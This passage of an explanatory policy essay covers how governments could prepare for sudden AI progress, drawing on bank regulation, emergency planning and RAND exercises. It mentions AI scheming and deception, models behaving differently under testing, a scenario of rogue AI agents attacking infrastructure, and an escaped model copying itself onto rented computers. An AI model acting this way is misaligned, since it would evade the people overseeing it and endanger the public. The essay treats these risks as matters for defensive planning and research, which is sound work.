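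This is meant to prevent a mistake that American planners made in the 2000s. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) worked from involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and harmful side effects from one to three.

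Finally, they sorted the capabilities using several decision rules. One favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects. Another counts only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, and a third considers only the worst cases. Governments with different attitudes to risk can apply different rules to the same ratings.

Governments could improvise very few of the capabilities the team rated. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing agencies could do part of the work.

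Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, officials could start work before they agree on how likely a disaster is. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each type of crisis, which costs very little. But coordination seldom stops a crisis by itself. When the team counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a system in use.

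Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only 28 percent. A government that built half the capabilities might therefore get much less than half the protection.

The trial is a demonstration, and Mengesha and colleagues treat its rankings as tentative. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they assigned the scores themselves. Many of the ratings concern actions no government has tried. Because the method gives every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios affects the results much as probabilities would. The method also identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when to do it.

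### Who pulls the trigger?

Companies' if-then commitments bind only the companies that make them. A government version would specify in advance what to measure, who measures it, who decides whether the result crosses the threshold, and what legal power they then use. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the AI's developers didn't intend).

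Measurements like these are open to dispute. "Half of AI research" could mean half the code, half the working hours or half the ideas, and a company could pass one of those thresholds years before another. The company has the best data but also a reason to interpret it in its own favor. A regulator may be more neutral but lack people who understand the data.

Even a precise threshold can lead to deadlock if the measurement is uncertain. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was close to a doubling, but so uncertain that a government whose trigger was a doubling could have spent months arguing about whether to act. Mengesha and colleagues compare this problem to climate negotiations, citing experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people paid into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Groups usually succeeded when they knew fairly precisely how much they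 needed, but usually failed when the amount was very uncertain.

A government could reduce the problem by attaching different measures to different degrees of certainty. If the top of the plausible range was above the threshold, the company would have to report every week. If the central estimate reached the threshold, the company would also have to admit independent testers. The government would restrict research only if the bottom of the range was above the threshold. METR's October estimate would have triggered weekly reports and probably testing, without anyone having to settle the true figure.

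People also disagree about how automatic a trigger should be. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public bodies to adopt controls that activate automatically when specified capabilities or patterns of incidents appear, but hasn't tested the idea. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic triggers because AI has already crossed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional examinations, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A reasonable compromise is a trigger that requires an official to decide by a deadline whether and how to respond.

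Suppose a company's own measurements show that automated research has made its progress ten times as fast as before. A government with a working plan might respond as follows.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed | Complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the measurement | The company | 24 hours | Day 1 |
| Run a prepared set of tests on the internal model | Government testers already based at the company | 3 days | Day 4 |
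| Choose between orders that lawyers have already drafted | One named official | 24 hours | Day 5 |
| Freeze the computing power available for automated research | The company, with auditors checking | 24 hours | Day 6 |
| Help hospitals, banks and power companies prepare | The cybersecurity agency | 4 days | Day 10 |
| Uphold the order or let it lapse | A court | 10 days | Day 20 |

By day 6, the company would have made about two months of progress at the old pace. At that rate, it would make more than three years' worth in the 17 weeks that the American government spent on its early-access framework. But the government could respond in six days only if it had already created a legal duty to report, trained testers and drafted orders.

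A model that escaped would leave even less time. If each copy took six hours to rent a computer and start another copy, one copy would become 16 in a day and about 65,000 in four days, provided it could pay for the computers. Officials would have to order containment before running the three days of tests.

### Remedies from bank regulation

In 2009, international regulators agreed that banks' capital requirements should include a second calculation, based on a year of severe stress. Under the original calculation, a quiet year halved the requirement in the earlier example from $2.2 billion to $1.1 billion. If prices moved by 2 percent a day in the stressful year, the second calculation adds $4.4 billion, however calm the markets have been lately. A quiet year then reduces the total from $6.6 billion to $5.5 billion, a fall of a sixth instead of a half.

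Regulators also introduced the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The suggested formula uses the ratio of total lending to the size of the economy. The buffer starts to rise when that ratio is two percentage points above its long-run trend, and reaches 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the ratio is ten points above. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the Bank of England cut the UK buffer from 1 percent to zero so that banks could keep lending.

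However, officials have to raise the buffer while everything still looks fine, and the US Federal Reserve kept its version at zero throughout the 2010s. The Bank of England has since adopted a normal setting of 2 percent, so that banks have something to draw on even if officials don't notice a boom.

An AI regulator could likewise base safety margins on the fastest period of progress on record instead of the most recent one. Suppose AI normally gains ten points of ability a year and safeguards take six months to build. A margin of five points would cover progress at the normal pace. But if AI gained 30 points a year during the fastest period on record, the margin should be 15 points, and the regulator should not reduce it after another year at the normal pace.

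The AI equivalent of bank capital would be resources that people could draw on in an emergency. These might include staff who can run a hospital without AI, computing power reserved for defending networks, and safety researchers who can leave their ordinary projects. Organisations could be required to hold more of these resources as they rely more on AI, just as the banks' buffer rises with lending.

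Stress tests also counteract complacency in calm periods, because they make institutions work out what would happen in a specified disaster, however unlikely it seems. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a deeper recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Even this deliberately pessimistic scenario was too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3 percent that year rather than the assumed 8.9 percent.

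In an AI stress test, regulators could assume that a model two years ahead of the trend appears next Monday. They might ask a hospital to work for three days without its network, or a bank to check payments when it can't trust a customer's voice or documents. Regulators couldn't calculate the losses as precisely as they can for a bank's loans, but they could see whether the hospital coped, require it to fix what failed and test it again.

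### Rehearsing a loss of control

Exercises can test the government's own response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players gave their advice, the scenario moved forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

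The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had gone rogue, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also realised they didn't know which systems the government could shut down, and that it had no detailed plan for doing so.

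The exercise was better at revealing missing plans than at testing solutions, because nobody knows whether isolating data centres would stop a real rogue AI. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes a participant in another simulation who also found "no plan, no manual". He doubted that anyone could write one covering every possible threat.

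*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps in detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, but a model may behave differently in a test. The companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control becomes an emergency. Containment might fail if an AI gained control of many resources before anyone noticed. The researchers recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

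Governments can borrow from fields where officials have to prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on the general emergency planning system it has developed since the early 2000s. Such a system should help settle who is in charge before a crisis begins, though China's didn't prevent early delays over COVID-19 in Wuhan.

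Britain's pandemic exercises exposed serious weaknesses that officials then failed to fix. Each weakness an exercise exposes therefore needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and another test.

### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They put visibility first, suggesting that companies report how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving and how people oversee the AI systems involved. Companies could also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, which would help outsiders estimate the returns to research effort. Governments could place independent auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power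 plants.

To steer an intelligence explosion, governments could require adequate safeguards before a company expands automated research, or limit how quickly AI's abilities may increase. They could agree with data centres on ways to pause particular research without shutting everything down. Some automated research systems could run only on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues also recommend that countries share information about incidents and run war games to reduce the risk of conflict.

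Their advice on adaptation includes emergency plans, medical defences against biological attacks, and AI tools that help officials work faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why speed matters by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but the people handling it would have thought no faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. AI advisers might help, but some agreements, such as how to share power after AI surpasses people, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

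Visibility is the best place to start, because the other measures depend on it and it doesn't restrict anyone's research. But detailed reports on a company's methods would be valuable to competitors and spies. Steering is much more contentious because it could slow companies down.

### Could policy keep progress gradual?

If governments or companies could keep AI progress gradual, institutions built for gradual progress might be enough. Two proposals from OpenAI in November 2026 could help keep it gradual. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, also a co-author of Chan's paper, suggested common limits with perplexity as a shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed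 limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. These limits would cap AI's ability but not how fast it rises. Suppose the limit is 120 on some scale and the best model is at 100. A company could jump to 119 in a week without breaking the agreement, though it might first have to show that its safeguards worked. Raising the limit to 150 could also cause a jump if companies had kept improving their methods in the meantime. To keep progress gradual, the agreement would also need to limit the rate of increase, for example to five points every three months.

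Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. Suppose a model gave the next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower figure is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it takes little compute to calculate and usually improves smoothly.

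Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop just short of the perplexity limit and keep improving the model with reinforcement learning, which comes after the text-prediction stage.

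Kaplan works for a competitor, but the history of AI progress supports him. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, which brought the clearest one-off jump in general ability so far, and a limit on perplexity might well have missed it. OpenAI's idea could withstand this objection, since the limits would rely only partly on perplexity, according to the Deccan Chronicle. An agreement could add private tests of problem solving and measures of the pace of research. It would also need a way to check unreleased models, or a company could break the limit in secret.

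### False alarms and emergency powers

Most alarms about a rare event will be false, even if the test is good. Suppose officials check an indicator every month for ten years, and there is a 20 percent chance of a break during that time. The indicator gives a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet months and detects 90 percent of breaks. Officials should expect about 2.4 false alarms and 0.18 real ones, so about 93 percent of alarms would be false. If they also required an alarm from a second, independent test of the same quality, about three-quarters of the confirmed alarms would be real, but they would miss 19 percent of breaks instead of 10 percent.

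A single alarm should therefore lead to a cheap response, such as more testing, and officials should explain beforehand that most first alarms will be false. They can save expensive measures for confirmed alarms. Two tests that use the same company's data are not really independent, so the second test should use data from another source.

Emergency powers can also be abused or outlast their purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow research at every company except one it favours. For more than 45 years, American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An order to restrict AI research would be safer if it ended after a few weeks unless the legislature voted to extend it. Published criteria and court review would make favouritism easier to challenge.

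### Would general resilience be a better purchase?

Specific plans are often designed for the last crisis. In the Federal Reserve's severe stress-test scenario for banks in 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but that scenario would probably not have exposed the problem anyway. AI planners could make the same mistake after 2026 by concentrating on cyberattacks. A varied set of scenarios helps, provided planners keep updating it. FEMA's scenarios from the mid-2000s still shaped its list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

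Institutions that cannot date a break have reason to build general resilience. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a national AI strategy. Backup systems that work without the internet are useful after a cyberattack, a storm or a faulty software update, so institutions can prepare without predicting which will happen.

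But resilience doesn't help a government find out that a company has automated its research, or give officials the power to intervene. It may also be too weak for the worst cases. Many players in RAND's exercise thought a rogue AI could fatally compromise current infrastructure. Resilience and specific plans work best together, because a minister who knows that hospitals can manage for three days without their networks is more likely to order a shutdown in time.

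### Which measures pay off even if no break comes?

Sarma and colleagues recommend investing first in things that are valuable whenever powerful AI arrives. People often argue that governments should prepare for an early break because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon, but Sarma and colleagues point out that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Too much caution can also do damage that is hard to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and useful research that nobody does.

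People who disagree about the odds of a break can agree more easily on measures that also have everyday benefits. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $100 billion of harm in a break. If it has no other use, it is worth the money only if the chance of a break is above 1 percent a year. If it also saves $800 million a year in ordinary use, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent.

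| Measure | Benefit if no break comes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI models | Safer ordinary releases and better purchasing | Competing with AI companies for staff |
| Manual backups in hospitals and power grids | Fewer failures in storms and ordinary cyberattacks | Equipment and training |
| A staffed line for reporting AI incidents | Faster responses to cases like the Medicare break-in | Small |
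| Reports on research inside AI companies | Better forecasts | Risk of leaking trade secrets |
| Exercises and named lead agencies | Practice for other emergencies | Officials' time |
| Draft orders to freeze automated research | Almost none | Small, unless someone abuses them |
| A speed limit on AI progress | More time to learn from each model | Delays to useful products and research |

Draft orders are worth writing even though they may never be useful, because they take little work. A speed limit is the hardest measure to justify if no break comes, since it could delay medical advances and other benefits for years. A government could prepare the legal power and the tests for a limit now and decide later whether to impose it.

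Sarma and colleagues also warn that many preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. A government could name a lead official, open a reporting line and draft its orders within weeks, but training a team of testers or giving every hospital a working backup would probably take years. If a break might come in 2027, it makes sense to finish the quick measures first but start the slow ones alongside them.
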